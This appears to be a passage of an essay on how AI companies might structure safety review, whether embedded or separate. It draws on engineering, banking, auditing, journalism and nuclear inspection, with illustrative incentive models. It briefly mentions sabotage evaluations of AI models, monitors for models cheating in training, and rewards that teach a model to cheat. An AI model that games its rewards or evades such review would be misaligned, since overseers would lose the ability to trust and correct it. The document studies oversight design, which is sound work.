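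A technical authority at an AI company would own these rules. If the head of post-training wanted to penalize a model's written reasoning in one run because the reasoning was embarrassing customers, he or she would need permission from an engineer who has no launch date to meet. The engineer could say yes, but the company would have a record of the exception and the reason for it.

The rules would make it harder for a team to drop a precaution under pressure without anyone else noticing, but following them all wouldn't prove that a model was safe. SUBSAFE is a good precedent for such a narrow aim because it leaves fires, weapons and reactors to other programs. An office in charge of "AI safety" in general would have much vaguer requirements to enforce.

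### Reviewers who see only what others show them

Reviewers also have to find out what happened. Schuett reports a common criticism of the three lines model, that overseers may not realize they are seeing only what the risk owners choose to show them. Making reviewers more skilled does little to solve this. If builders pass on 60% of problems and reviewers recognize 90% of those, the reviewers catch 54% of all problems. Perfect reviewers would catch 60%, while the original reviewers would catch 81% if builders passed on 90%.

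The simplest remedy is to give reviewers the same access as the people they review. Anthropic did this for its Stress-Testing team. It also gave METR a good deal of private information for the 2025 sabotage report, including an unredacted copy, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions (METR, 2026). METR also assessed whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable, which gave readers an outside opinion on them.

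In both years, METR also saw a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review. This probably helped METR find weaknesses quickly, but it also made the two reviews less independent. METR may have been more likely to miss anything the internal team had missed.

Reviewers can also do their own technical work. The Columbia board admired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that verifies rockets for the US Air Force before launch. It has its own laboratories and about 2,200 technical staff, and it follows a rocket from the first design requirements until after the flight. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches it verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the rockets, so verification may explain only part of the gap. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that Ray Johnson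 of the Aerospace Corporation told Congress his organization was completely separate from the programs it checked but worked closely with the Air Force. A reviewer of AI systems would need its own processors to work this way.

A third remedy is to make the builders keep records and to treat missing records as a failure. Under SUBSAFE, a submarine can't be certified without signed evidence of the materials, work and tests, even if the work was done well. Auditors also watch some of the work in progress, so they don't depend entirely on the paperwork. Boeing also required records but did not enforce the requirement reliably. In 2023 workers at its factory opened a panel in the side of a new 737 MAX and left out four bolts when they closed it. Nobody had made the required record of opening the panel, so no inspector knew to check it. The panel blew out during an Alaska Airlines flight in January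 2024.

AI companies have an advantage here because computers can record much of a training run automatically. A reviewer with direct access to the logs could see when a team had changed a reward, even if nobody mentioned it. But the logs wouldn't record why the team made the change or what its members thought when the results came in.

Reviewers need people inside the projects to keep them informed. NASA's technical warrant holders relied on project engineers called trusted agents for this. Dulac and colleagues identified these agents as a weakness in the design. The warrant holders were protected from budget and schedule pressure, but the agents still had their own project work to finish. When that work piled up, they had less time to investigate problems and were likely to become less sensitive to them.

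## Whether one job can hold both building and checking

Like NASA's trusted agents, an embedded safety researcher may have to fit safety work around other duties. Economists have a theory of when it makes sense to give one person both kinds of work. There is also evidence from bank employees who check risk, and from accountants who help run a division while reporting on it to head office.

### One person, two tasks

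*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay American teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expected that teachers paid this way would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which are much harder to measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

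Rewarding people for one task gives them a reason to neglect their other tasks. This problem arises at AI companies, where the head of post-training can get a coding benchmark score by the next morning, but nobody has a comparable score for how carefully a researcher looked for hidden goals.

Suppose a researcher on the post-training team divides her effort between capability work, *t*1, and safety work, *t*2. The cost to her is

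½(*t*1² + *t*2² + 2γ·*t*1·*t*2).

The last term describes how the two tasks affect each other. If γ is positive, they compete, because an afternoon spent speeding up training leaves less time and energy for safety. If γ is negative, each task makes the other easier, perhaps because she learns the training code once and uses it for both. The company rewards each unit of capability work with *a*1 and each unit of safety work with *a*2. These rewards can include promotion and colleagues' respect as well as money.

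She adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals the extra strain. If she does some of both, her safety effort is

*t*2 = (*a*2 − γ·*a*1) / (1 − γ²).

If this is negative, she does no safety work. Suppose capability work earns her 1 per unit and safety work only 0.4, because the company finds safety work harder to measure.

| Job | γ | Capability effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
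| Both tasks, which compete | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety only | n/a | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both tasks, which help each other | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

When the tasks compete, the formula gives (0.4 − 0.5)/0.75, which is below zero, so she does no safety work even though the company rewards it. A specialist offered the same modest reward supplies 0.4. When each task makes the other easier, the combined job yields (0.4 + 0.5)/0.75 = 1.2, three times the specialist's amount.

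These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured γ for AI researchers. But whenever rewards favor capability work, a person in a combined job does more safety work than a specialist if γ is negative, and less if γ is positive. Whether to embed safety researchers therefore depends partly on the sign of γ.

### When the tasks compete

Alignment work often improves the product, but that doesn't show that γ is negative. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the optimal reward depends on whether doing one task makes the other easier for the same person, not on whether the results are worth more together. Alignment work that improves the product helps embedding in a different way, by giving the head of post-training a reason to raise *a*2. Safety work that only delays a launch doesn't provide that reason.

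The sign of γ probably differs from one kind of safety work to another. Building a monitor for cheating during training and writing the training tasks both require understanding those tasks, so one person may do both more easily than two. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes biological knowledge and days of patient work, and helps very little with the training code. In the week before a launch, safety and capability work compete for nearly everyone's time. Capability work might also help a new safety researcher a great deal for six months, while she learns how the system works, and mostly take up her time after that. This would favor lending safety researchers to training teams for limited periods.

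Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They concluded that each task should be the responsibility of only one person, and that one job should contain the easily measured tasks and the other the hard-to-measure ones. The worker with the easily measured tasks gets stronger rewards and works harder, while the other gets weaker rewards and a lighter load, so as not to be tempted to neglect duties the employer can barely observe.

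If the tasks compete completely for a worker's effort, this result supports a separate safety job whose holder earns nothing for a better benchmark score. This part of the model assumes that they do, because the worker's cost depends only on total effort, which is the same as setting γ to 1. A company therefore can't use the result to find out whether its own tasks compete completely.

Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves list other limits, including that an employer can't always separate quality from output. An engineer who writes a reward for a training task has to take care herself as she writes it. A company can hire specialists to look for her mistakes, but the people who build the model will always have to do some of the safety work.

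### Researchers who care about safety anyway

Many safety researchers would do some of the work even if their employer didn't reward it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for such motives. They assume that teachers want to teach some higher-level thinking even without being paid for it, and they point out that these motives matter much more when a job contains several tasks.

Let *m* be the researcher's personal concern for safety, which is added to *a*2. The tasks compete again, with γ = 0.5. If *m* is 0.3, she now puts (0.7 − 0.5)/0.75, or about 0.27, into safety. If *m* is 0.1, the numerator is zero and she does no safety work.

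If the researcher's concern for safety falls from 0.3 to 0.1, her safety work falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in the specialist job, a loss of less than a third, but it stops entirely in the combined job. Even with a concern of 0.3, she does less safety work in the combined job than a specialist who doesn't care about safety at all, who supplies 0.4.

A company that hires worried people and embeds them in a capabilities team therefore relies on *m* staying the same, but working beside that team every day might change it.

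### Changing the rewards instead of the structure

A company can also keep the combined job and lower the reward for capability work. If it cuts that reward from 1 to 0.5, with γ still at 0.5 and no personal concern, the researcher puts 0.2 into safety, but her capability effort drops from 1 to 0.4. Few heads of post-training would accept that drop for their whole team, though they might accept it for two people out of forty.

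Holmstrom and Milgrom go further for jobs in which neglecting the unmeasured part would ruin the whole result. Their example is a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail. In the model, any bonus for speed makes the contractor neglect everything else, so the best contract pays a fixed price. A fixed price works because people will do a certain amount of work for it and don't much mind how they divide that work, so they can follow the homeowner's wishes.

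An embedded researcher on a flat salary might likewise divide her time as the company asks. But staff at AI companies often own shares, and people on a capabilities team also get praise and promotions for improving the model. Canceling her annual bonus would therefore not be enough to make her indifferent between building and checking.

Another remedy is to forbid the competing task. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that many offices ban personal telephone calls because a total ban is easier to enforce than a rule that limits calls to 2% of the working day. Bans are most useful when the employer can't measure the main job well. An AI company could bar embedded safety staff from product work, which would be simpler than enforcing a limit of a fifth of their time. They would still sit with the team and hear its news, but they would miss whatever they could learn from doing capability work themselves.

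There is some evidence that firms design jobs around what they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry, where some firms employed salespeople and others used independent agents. Firms were more likely to employ their salespeople when managers found it hard to measure each person's sales, and this difficulty was the best predictor of which arrangement a firm used. That fits the theory, but selling is very different from checking a colleague's work.

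The model also leaves out the researcher's incentive to avoid finding faults in her own work. If she finds one in training data she chose, the benchmark score may fall and the launch may slip. Suppose each unit of safety effort reduces her rewards by 0.9 in this way. Even in the favorable case, where learning the code once helps with both jobs (γ = −0.5), her safety effort falls from 1.2 to (0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5)/0.75 = 0.

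### Paying people to take sides

One response is to have two people argue for opposite causes, as lawyers do in court, instead of asking anyone to be balanced. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organization may do better this way.

Suppose a company has released a model to a small group of customers and must decide whether to widen access, withdraw the model or leave things as they are. Evidence of large benefits would justify widening access, and evidence of serious harm would justify withdrawal. If both turn up, or neither does, the company changes nothing. Looking for each kind of evidence takes one unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The company can't observe how hard people look, and it can base bonuses only on the final decision.

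In this simplified version, the company first asks a single analyst to look for both kinds of evidence. It pays her a bonus only when something changes, because she could earn a bonus for no change by doing nothing. The chance of a change is 30% if she looks for one kind of evidence and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% if she looks for both. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because what she finds may cancel what she already has. To make that search worthwhile for her, the bonus must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3 units. On average the company pays 0.42 × 8.3 = 3.5 units.

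Suppose instead that the company hires two advocates and pays each one only if the decision goes their way. When both search, each wins 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time, so a bonus of 1/0.21, or about 4.8 units, is enough. The company pays 2 units on average, which equals the cost of the effort, while the balanced analyst costs 75% more. If each search succeeded at least half the time, a second search would not raise the analyst's chance of a bonus, so no bonus of this kind could persuade her to look at both sides.

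This is an argument for an AI company to give someone the job of finding reasons not to launch, and to judge that person on how well they do it, since the capabilities team already has people looking for reasons to launch.

The result depends on several conditions, one of which is that the company cannot pay for evidence directly. If it can, it could offer the single analyst 1/0.3, or about 3.3 units, for each solid finding on either side, and she would again cost 2 units on average. This approach suits some safety work, such as finding prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Even then, advocates may be the better choice. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward the information itself and finds that partisan agents still cost less than impartial ones. A researcher who already fears a launch, for example, needs little encouragement to look for reasons to delay it.

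The evidence must also be hard facts that the other side can't explain away. A prompt that produces working instructions for a weapon meets this standard, but many signs of deception don't, and two advocates could argue about those signs for weeks without helping an executive decide.

Advocates also have a reason to keep quiet about findings that hurt their case. If someone on the training team comes across a worrying result, the safety advocate needs to be able to find it independently. Access to checkpoints and records therefore matters more under this theory, which allows the builders to be one-sided.

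The two sides also need comparable resources. Suppose strong evidence exists both for widening access to the model and for withdrawing it. The capabilities side has plenty of processors and finds its evidence 90% of the time, while the safety side finds its evidence only 30% of the time. The executive hears an unanswered case for widening access in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of such decisions. Tying the executive's bonus to the launch would make this worse, because the theory requires a judge who doesn't favor either side.

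### Banks with strong risk offices

Banks provide some of the best evidence on whether powerful checkers reduce harm. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) studied American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, before and during the financial crisis. From hand-collected information on how the 74 largest listed companies organized risk management, it built an index of the risk function's strength and independence. The index includes whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

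Companies with a higher score before the crisis had lower tail risk (smaller losses on their worst days) once it began, and fewer of their borrowers stopped repaying. Their profits and share prices also held up better. The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* followed companies from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

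That last result is evidence against the idea that strong risk offices only cost money. But careful banks may be more likely to choose strong risk officers, so it doesn't prove that the offices made the banks safer. A cautious chief executive might promote the head of risk and turn down doubtful mortgages in the same year. Turning down the mortgages would then explain the smaller losses, and the promotion would be another sign of caution.

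In their 2010 paper, Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself from 2000 to 2008, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. They also allowed for size, profitability and the chief executive's pay incentives, and the link survived a further check for risk and risk controls influencing each other over time. But comparing a bank with itself doesn't help if a new chief executive changes both its risk controls and its risk-taking at once. The bias could also run the other way. A bank that plans to take big risks might hire a strong risk officer to manage them, which would make the officer look less useful than he or she was.

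A better test would follow banks that had to strengthen their risk offices. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, required large banks to have a risk committee on the board and, at the largest, a chief risk officer who reports directly to both that committee and the chief executive. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* treats the law as a natural experiment. It also suggests that such a law might change nothing, because banks could comply while treating the new requirements as a nuisance. Ellul and Yerramilli's data come mostly from years when banks could choose how much power to give a risk officer, so their results may not carry over to officers a bank never wanted. An AI company could respond to outside pressure similarly, by appointing a head of risk and keeping that person out of important decisions.

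The index also measures the risk chief's standing more than how separate the risk staff are. The score is higher when the risk chief is well paid and is one of the top executives, and it doesn't depend on where junior analysts sit. So the study is better evidence for having a powerful head of safety than for moving every safety researcher out of the capabilities teams.

### Accountants who answer to two bosses

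Evidence about people lower down comes from business-unit controllers, the accountants who work inside the divisions of large companies. A controller helps the division's manager make decisions and must also report truthfully to head office on how the division is doing. Hartmann (2014), in *Finance*, describes this as a conflict of interest, because controllers may become less objective when reporting on decisions they helped make.

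The usual ideal is a "strong" controller, who serves both the division and head office well. *Why Controllers Compromise on their Fiduciary Duties* (Eskenazi, Hartmann and Rietdijk, 2016) traces the term to the management scholar Vijay Sathe, who also described three less desirable types. An "involved" controller puts the division first, an "independent" one puts head office first, and a "split" arrangement gives the two duties to different people. An AI company has similar choices for its evaluators.

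Stressing controllers' duty to head office may not make them more honest. Maas and Matějka surveyed 134 controllers for *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers* (2009). Those whose companies put more emphasis on this duty reported more role conflict, meaning incompatible demands, and more role ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about what the job required. Both were related to misreporting of data in the division.

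This counts against the simple view that a stronger reporting line to head office makes a controller's reports more reliable. A controller with two demanding bosses may let some bad figures through to keep working with the local boss.

It does not show that the stronger line increases misreporting overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising the emphasis on head office by one standard deviation raises role conflict by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of role conflict raises misreporting by 0.3. Misreporting then rises by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 through role conflict. If the emphasis also directly reduces misreporting by 0.15, because head office checks the figures more carefully, misreporting falls by 0.06 overall. Reverse causation is also possible here, because a company that has caught a division misreporting may respond by tightening head office's control over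 the controller.

Putting the division first also has drawbacks. In *Organizational slack in decentralized firms*, Indjejikian and Matejka (2006) found that more emphasis on controllers' duties to the division was associated with more slack, meaning targets that the division's managers could reach too easily. Eskenazi and colleagues also cite experiments in which pressure from an immediate superior led controllers to break explicit company policies.

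People respond to that pressure in very different ways. Hartmann and Maas (2010) gave 136 management accountants a story about a company division whose manager and controller both think it can earn a 13.5% return next year. The manager, who is about to miss this year's target, asks for a budget based on 11%, and head office will almost certainly never find out. The accountants judged how likely the controller was to go along.

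Some versions of the story described a controller who had taken part in the division's decisions. This involvement made accountants who scored high on Machiavellianism, a personality trait linked to manipulating others, more likely to give in, but it made those who scored low less likely to do so. An AI company that embeds its evaluators can't assume either effect, and it will have trouble predicting from a job interview which one it will get.

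Sensitivity to other people's feelings may matter too. Eskenazi and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 29 controllers as they looked at emotional facial expressions. Those with a stronger mirroring response, which the researchers took as a sign of this sensitivity, were more inclined to misreport when a manager's personal interests were at stake. The sample was small and the controllers were responding to written scenarios, but the finding suggests a trade-off for embedding. A company that wants evaluators to fit in well with engineers will tend to pick people who respond to others' feelings, and they may also be more inclined to misreport.

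*What makes a good controller?* (Bouwens, 2021) reports results for 177 controllers that bear on the effects of a second reporting line. Controllers who were accountable to a higher department showed more initiative but were also more likely to leave. That accountability had no statistically significant relationship with earnings management, the practice of adjusting reported profits to look better. Earnings management was higher where controllers had more role conflict and lower where they had more influence. All the factors in the analysis together accounted for about a quarter of the differences between controllers in earnings management.

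Bouwens concluded that controllers can do what companies expect of them only if the organization tolerates dissent. Controllers will notice fewer mistakes if their company wants them to.

These studies describe people who have to help a division and report on it at the same time. They are mostly a warning about a compromise that may look attractive, in which an evaluator stays on the post-training team but also reports to the head of safety. One of her bosses would want the launch to go smoothly, and the other would want every doubtful result recorded. A company that makes this change should probably also stop asking her to help the team meet its launch date. The studies give no reason to avoid separate reviewers, who don't have to help the capabilities team at all.

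## Whether working beside a team changes what safety staff believe and say

The multitask model treats a researcher's personal concern for safety, *m*, as fixed, but sitting with a capabilities team might lower it. That matters because a combined job depends heavily on *m*. Even if nobody threatens them, researchers might come to like their colleagues and gradually adopt their view of the job.

### From shared lunches to a narrower job

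Suppose a researcher who has doubts about rapid scaling joins a post-training team. She eats lunch with the engineers and finds most of them thoughtful. Before a launch, she works late with everyone else for three weeks, and when the model ships she is proud of it too. By then she calls the team "we". Psychologists call this identification, meaning that people define themselves partly as members of a group and take its interests as their own.

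Identifying with the team could then change which objections seem reasonable to a safety researcher. She still feels like a good colleague when she asks for two more days to rerun a test, but she would feel like an outsider if she asked whether the company should train the next model at all. So she stops asking that question, and after a while she stops thinking about it. She now has a custodial orientation toward the purpose of her job, meaning that she accepts it as given, though she may be as inventive as ever about its methods.

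Contact with a capabilities team may lead to shared deadlines, then to identification with the team, a narrower sense of what is reasonable, and finally a custodial orientation. Any of these four steps can fail. People often like colleagues without adopting their goals, and a bad launch can breed resentment instead of loyalty. If 70% of the embedded researchers at each stage went on to the next, about 24% (0.7⁴) would reach the last one, so the process could be real and still leave most of them largely unchanged.

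### Why an objection might disappear

Suppose three evaluators, Ana, Ben and Chloe, think in January that their company should delay any model that gives dangerous instructions in 3 of 20 attempts. By June all three sit with the post-training team. A new model gives dangerous instructions in 3 of 20 attempts, and none of them objects.

Ana has learned from the engineers that the scoring program mistakes a harmless laboratory recipe for a dangerous one. That was a good reason to change her mind, and she might never have found out if she had worked in another building. Ben still thinks the company should wait, but he expects to lose a promotion if he objects. Chloe has heard colleagues call such results noise so often that she now agrees, although nobody has shown her any evidence.

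An executive who counts objections can't tell Ana, Ben and Chloe apart, but the same remedy wouldn't work for all three. An anonymous channel would bring out Ben's objection, but Chloe no longer has one to report. Moving Chloe to a different team might restore her doubts, while moving Ana would waste what she knows.

Most research on people who work beside those they judge can show that these people are more lenient, but not why.

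### Auditors and their clients

Auditors may spend months of every year in a client's offices. In 2000 the Independence Standards Board, which then set independence rules for American auditors, named familiarity with the client as one of five threats to their independence. But *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) points out that auditors need that familiarity to understand a client's business.

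Bamber and Iyer surveyed practicing auditors about how strongly they identified with a client and how they would handle a disagreement over its accounts. Auditors who identified more with the client were more likely to accept the client's preferred accounting treatment. Those with more experience, or a stronger attachment to the auditing profession, were less likely to accept it.

Surveys in Sweden found much the same. *Auditors' identification with their clients* (Svanberg and Öhman, 2015) surveyed 141 auditors at firms outside the four largest. Auditors who identified more with a client were more likely to give way to it and to do other things that lower the quality of an audit. *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics* asked 152 experienced audit partners how they would open a negotiation with their largest client. Partners who identified more with that client were more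 likely to choose conceding or compromising.

Clients can also sway auditors by means other than identification. Neidermeyer (2017) reports a survey of 198 auditors in Sweden on transformational leadership, which relies on inspiring people with a vision. Auditors who saw more of it in a client's leaders were less objective, and identification explained only part of the effect. This is a little worrying for AI companies, whose leaders often talk about a historic mission. A safety researcher could find that talk persuasive without feeling like a member of the post-training team.

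These surveys measured auditors' identification with clients and their leniency at the same time, mostly by asking the auditors about themselves. An auditor who has found a client honest for ten years may both identify with it and accept its word, and accepting its word may be sensible. Distinguishing bias from justified trust would have required knowing which clients deserved the benefit of the doubt.

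Some kinds of attachment may even help. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle distinguished between auditors identifying with a client (feeling at one with it) and being committed to it (closer to feeling responsible for it). Identification reduced the auditors' objectivity, while commitment increased it. An embedded researcher could similarly care a lot about whether the team does good work without thinking of herself as one of its engineers.

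A professional identity might also protect an embedded researcher, but perhaps only if something keeps reminding her of it. In *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer takes this condition from social identity theory and examines it among auditors. Auditors have licenses and written professional standards to remind them, while AI safety researchers have conferences and friends in the field, which are easy to neglect before a launch.

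### Reporters who traveled with soldiers

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US military attached more than 600 journalists to its units. The journalists ate, slept and traveled with the soldiers, who also protected them. *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) compared stories by embedded reporters with other war reporting. It used 291 articles from four large American newspapers, covering the first five days of ground operations in that invasion, in Afghanistan in 2001 and in the Gulf War of 1991.

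| Average score | Embedded | Not embedded | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable tone toward the military | 4.27 | 3.42 | 1 to 7 |
| Trustworthiness of the troops described | 4.66 | 3.92 | 1 to 5 |
| Focus on particular episodes over context | 4.56 | 2.82 | 1 to 5 |

The gap in tone is about one standard deviation, which is large for a study of this kind. The midpoint of the tone scale is 4, so embedded reporters were slightly favorable and the others somewhat unfavorable. The study doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, so the gap doesn't prove that embedding made reporters too lenient. Embedded reporters also watched different events, and one who sees a medic treat a wounded prisoner and writes about it has learned something, as Ana did.

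The design has other weaknesses. Pfau and colleagues describe the result as a comparison within the Iraq war, but the article counts in their tables add up only if the groups include all three wars, so differences between the wars may account for some of the gap. Four public affairs staff from the Defense Department scored the articles. Pfau and colleagues argue that any sympathy the scorers had for the military would have raised both groups' scores. That argument is weaker because the scorers knew which reporters were embedded, having worked it out from each article.

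Pfau and colleagues also expected coverage of Iraq as a whole to be more favorable than coverage of the earlier wars, because so many reporters were embedded, but it was not. Its tone averaged 3.70, between 3.50 for Afghanistan and 3.90 for the Gulf War.

The largest difference in the table, and perhaps the most important for AI companies, is that embedded reporters wrote detailed accounts of one unit and said much less about the purpose of the war. They could see little beyond their own unit, which is enough to explain the difference without any change of loyalty. A safety researcher on the post-training team might likewise stop asking whether the company should build the next model because the question never comes up in her daily work.

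### Examiners inside banks

Government examiners work full time in the offices of the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the New York Fed's supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. Some said colleagues had become too deferential to the banks where they were stationed, and one claimed to have seen this "capture" set in within three weeks on the job.

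Three weeks is very fast for a change of belief. It sounds more like people learning what they could safely say, which is the subject of much of the report. Beim found that staff at the New York Fed were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus softened examination findings. These staff already worked for an employer separate from the banks, with its own budget and legal powers, and their trouble came partly from inside it.

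The later case of Carmen Segarra looks similar. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and fired her after about seven months. She said her own managers had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest, and that the Fed fired her because she refused. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

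Interviews and one disputed dismissal can't show how often examiners are lenient with banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) offers a better comparison. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance, so both groups judge the same bank within a short time. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks in states with more lenient examiners also failed more often, which suggests that better local knowledge doesn't fully explain the leniency.

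State agencies seemed to be more lenient mainly because they worried about the local economy, and partly because they had fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. It shows that people who share an interest with those they check can be more lenient even when they have a separate reporting line. Because it compares agencies, it can't show what happens to an examiner who moves into a bank's offices.

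### Nuclear inspectors and the ten-year limit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978 and has tried from early on to limit this sort of attachment. These resident inspectors usually live near the plant. NRC (2022) guidance discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about any earlier relationships. The updated inspection manual, NRC (2026), also has them spend at least a week each year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity".

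The best-known protection is a limit on how long an inspector can stay at one plant. In 1997 NRC staff wrote that the limit, then five years, appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but they were preparing to try seven years to balance objectivity against experience. Seven years then remained the maximum until September 2025 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025), although a second set of guidance allowed exceptions from 2024. The inspector general found that the two sets of guidance were inconsistent, which could create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

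The commission has since raised the limit from seven years to ten. Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2025), which sets out the order, cites "continued difficulty" in filling the posts. Commissioner Christopher Hanson explained in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) that having to move at least every seven years made these jobs harder to fill. The agency's staff judged that other safeguards would detect any inspector who lost objectivity over a longer stay.

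That may be right, but the NRC will have trouble confirming it. The commission told staff to assess the effect on recruitment and retention but didn't mention objectivity in its order. The NRC tracks a measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience", which was rated red for 2025 because of a government shutdown. Judging by the name, it covers whether inspectors gain experience elsewhere, which wouldn't necessarily show whether they have become too attached to their own plant.

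An AI company that copied the rule would need a much shorter limit, since ten years is longer than most AI companies' safety teams have existed. It would also lose some expertise each time a researcher moved. If a researcher needs three months to learn the training code, that takes up a quarter of a one-year posting or an eighth of a two-year posting. The NRC reduces this loss by letting a new inspector overlap with the old one for about three months.

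### Government evaluators in AI companies

AI companies may soon have something like resident inspectors. Three members of the House of Representatives have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that two rival bills would rely on independent organizations instead. Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft isn't law, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

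Government evaluators would have no launch bonus and no manager inside the company, so they would avoid the most obvious pressure on embedded staff, but they would still have daily contact with the company's employees. Bank examiners and resident inspectors have worked the same way, and their agencies came to worry about their objectivity. If Congress passes the bill, the regulator will have to decide how long an evaluator can stay at one company and whether a second evaluator from elsewhere should repeat some of the tests.

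An evaluator in this position would also need a manager who welcomes bad news. Otherwise the government could pay for excellent access and then soften the findings at its own headquarters, as Beim described.

### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

The closest evidence from technology companies is somewhat old and comes from staff who worked on fairness, transparency and other social effects of AI. Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury interviewed 26 of these practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). The practitioners' companies mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and often left it unclear who was accountable for a problem. They also rewarded other work more, so someone who spent a month finding that a product treated one group of customers badly might have little to show at appraisal time.

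Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies centered on software launches, and to quantify their concerns when those companies rewarded measurable results. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships these staff depended on, so someone who had spent a year winning over a product manager might have to start again with a new one.

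Because the companies gave ethics work so little formal support, people had to raise problems in their own name and risk their own standing. Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greatest for people from marginalized backgrounds. Former OpenAI staff have since also complained of pressure to release products.

These interviews fit Ben much better than Chloe, because most interviewees still believed in the work and resented how hard it was to do. But interviewers who look for ethics staff will rarely find someone who has stopped caring about ethics and happily become a product manager. They may also miss people who left in frustration. The studies are good evidence that objecting had negative personal consequences, but weak evidence on whether working beside a team changes beliefs.

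The two studies also don't support either structure over the other. Both covered people in a range of positions, and a specialist in a central ethics office can face the same launch schedule as one on a product team.

### How belonging can make objections easier

Groups often give trusted members more latitude, a benefit of membership that the chain from contact to a custodial orientation leaves out. The psychologist Edwin Hollander called this idiosyncrasy credit in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958). People earn credit by being competent and respecting the group's norms, and they can draw on it later when they depart from those norms.

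In a 1960 experiment by Hollander, groups of engineering students worked through a series of choices with a planted member who was nearly always right. In some groups he broke the agreed procedures from the start, and in others he followed them for a while first. The groups took his advice more readily if he had followed the procedures at first.

This is encouraging for an embedded researcher. After she fixes a few broken training runs, her team may listen to things it would ignore from a stranger. But the months she spends earning that credit may also change what she wants to use it to say, which is the trade-off Van Maanen and Schein described. Hollander's students worked together for one session, which was long enough to earn credit but probably too short to change their outlook.

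People also take criticism better from members of their own group. In *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002), Australians read identical criticisms of Australia and were less defensive when they thought another Australian had made them. A post-training engineer may similarly accept "our reward is teaching the model to cheat" from a teammate but resent the same sentence in a memo from the safety office.

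Identifying with a group can motivate dissent. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), Dominic Packer argued that strongly committed members will challenge a group's norms when they think the norms harm it, while weakly committed members are more likely to keep quiet or leave. A researcher strongly committed to her team might therefore try hard to stop it from releasing a model that would disgrace it. It's less clear that she would do the same about a risk that falls mainly on people outside the company, because Packer's argument depends on members seeing harm to the group itself.

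*Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (Meyerson and Scully, 1995) describes people who spend years committed both to their organization and to a cause at odds with its culture. These "tempered radicals" push for small changes that colleagues can accept, and they save their radical language for other audiences. Many safety researchers at AI companies would recognize themselves in this description.

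Meyerson and Scully did not think this was easy. Tempered radicals risk looking like hypocrites to both sides, and those who put off their demands until they are senior may no longer want to make them by then. Close ties to people outside the organization who share their cause help them stay committed to it. An AI company could make such ties easier for its embedded researchers, for instance by giving them a weekly meeting with safety staff from other teams and time to attend outside conferences. This would also remind them what profession they belong to, which is the purpose Bauer examined.

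However, tempered radicals are people who kept their commitments. The article explains how someone can do that but does not estimate how many people try and fail.

### Separate units have a culture too

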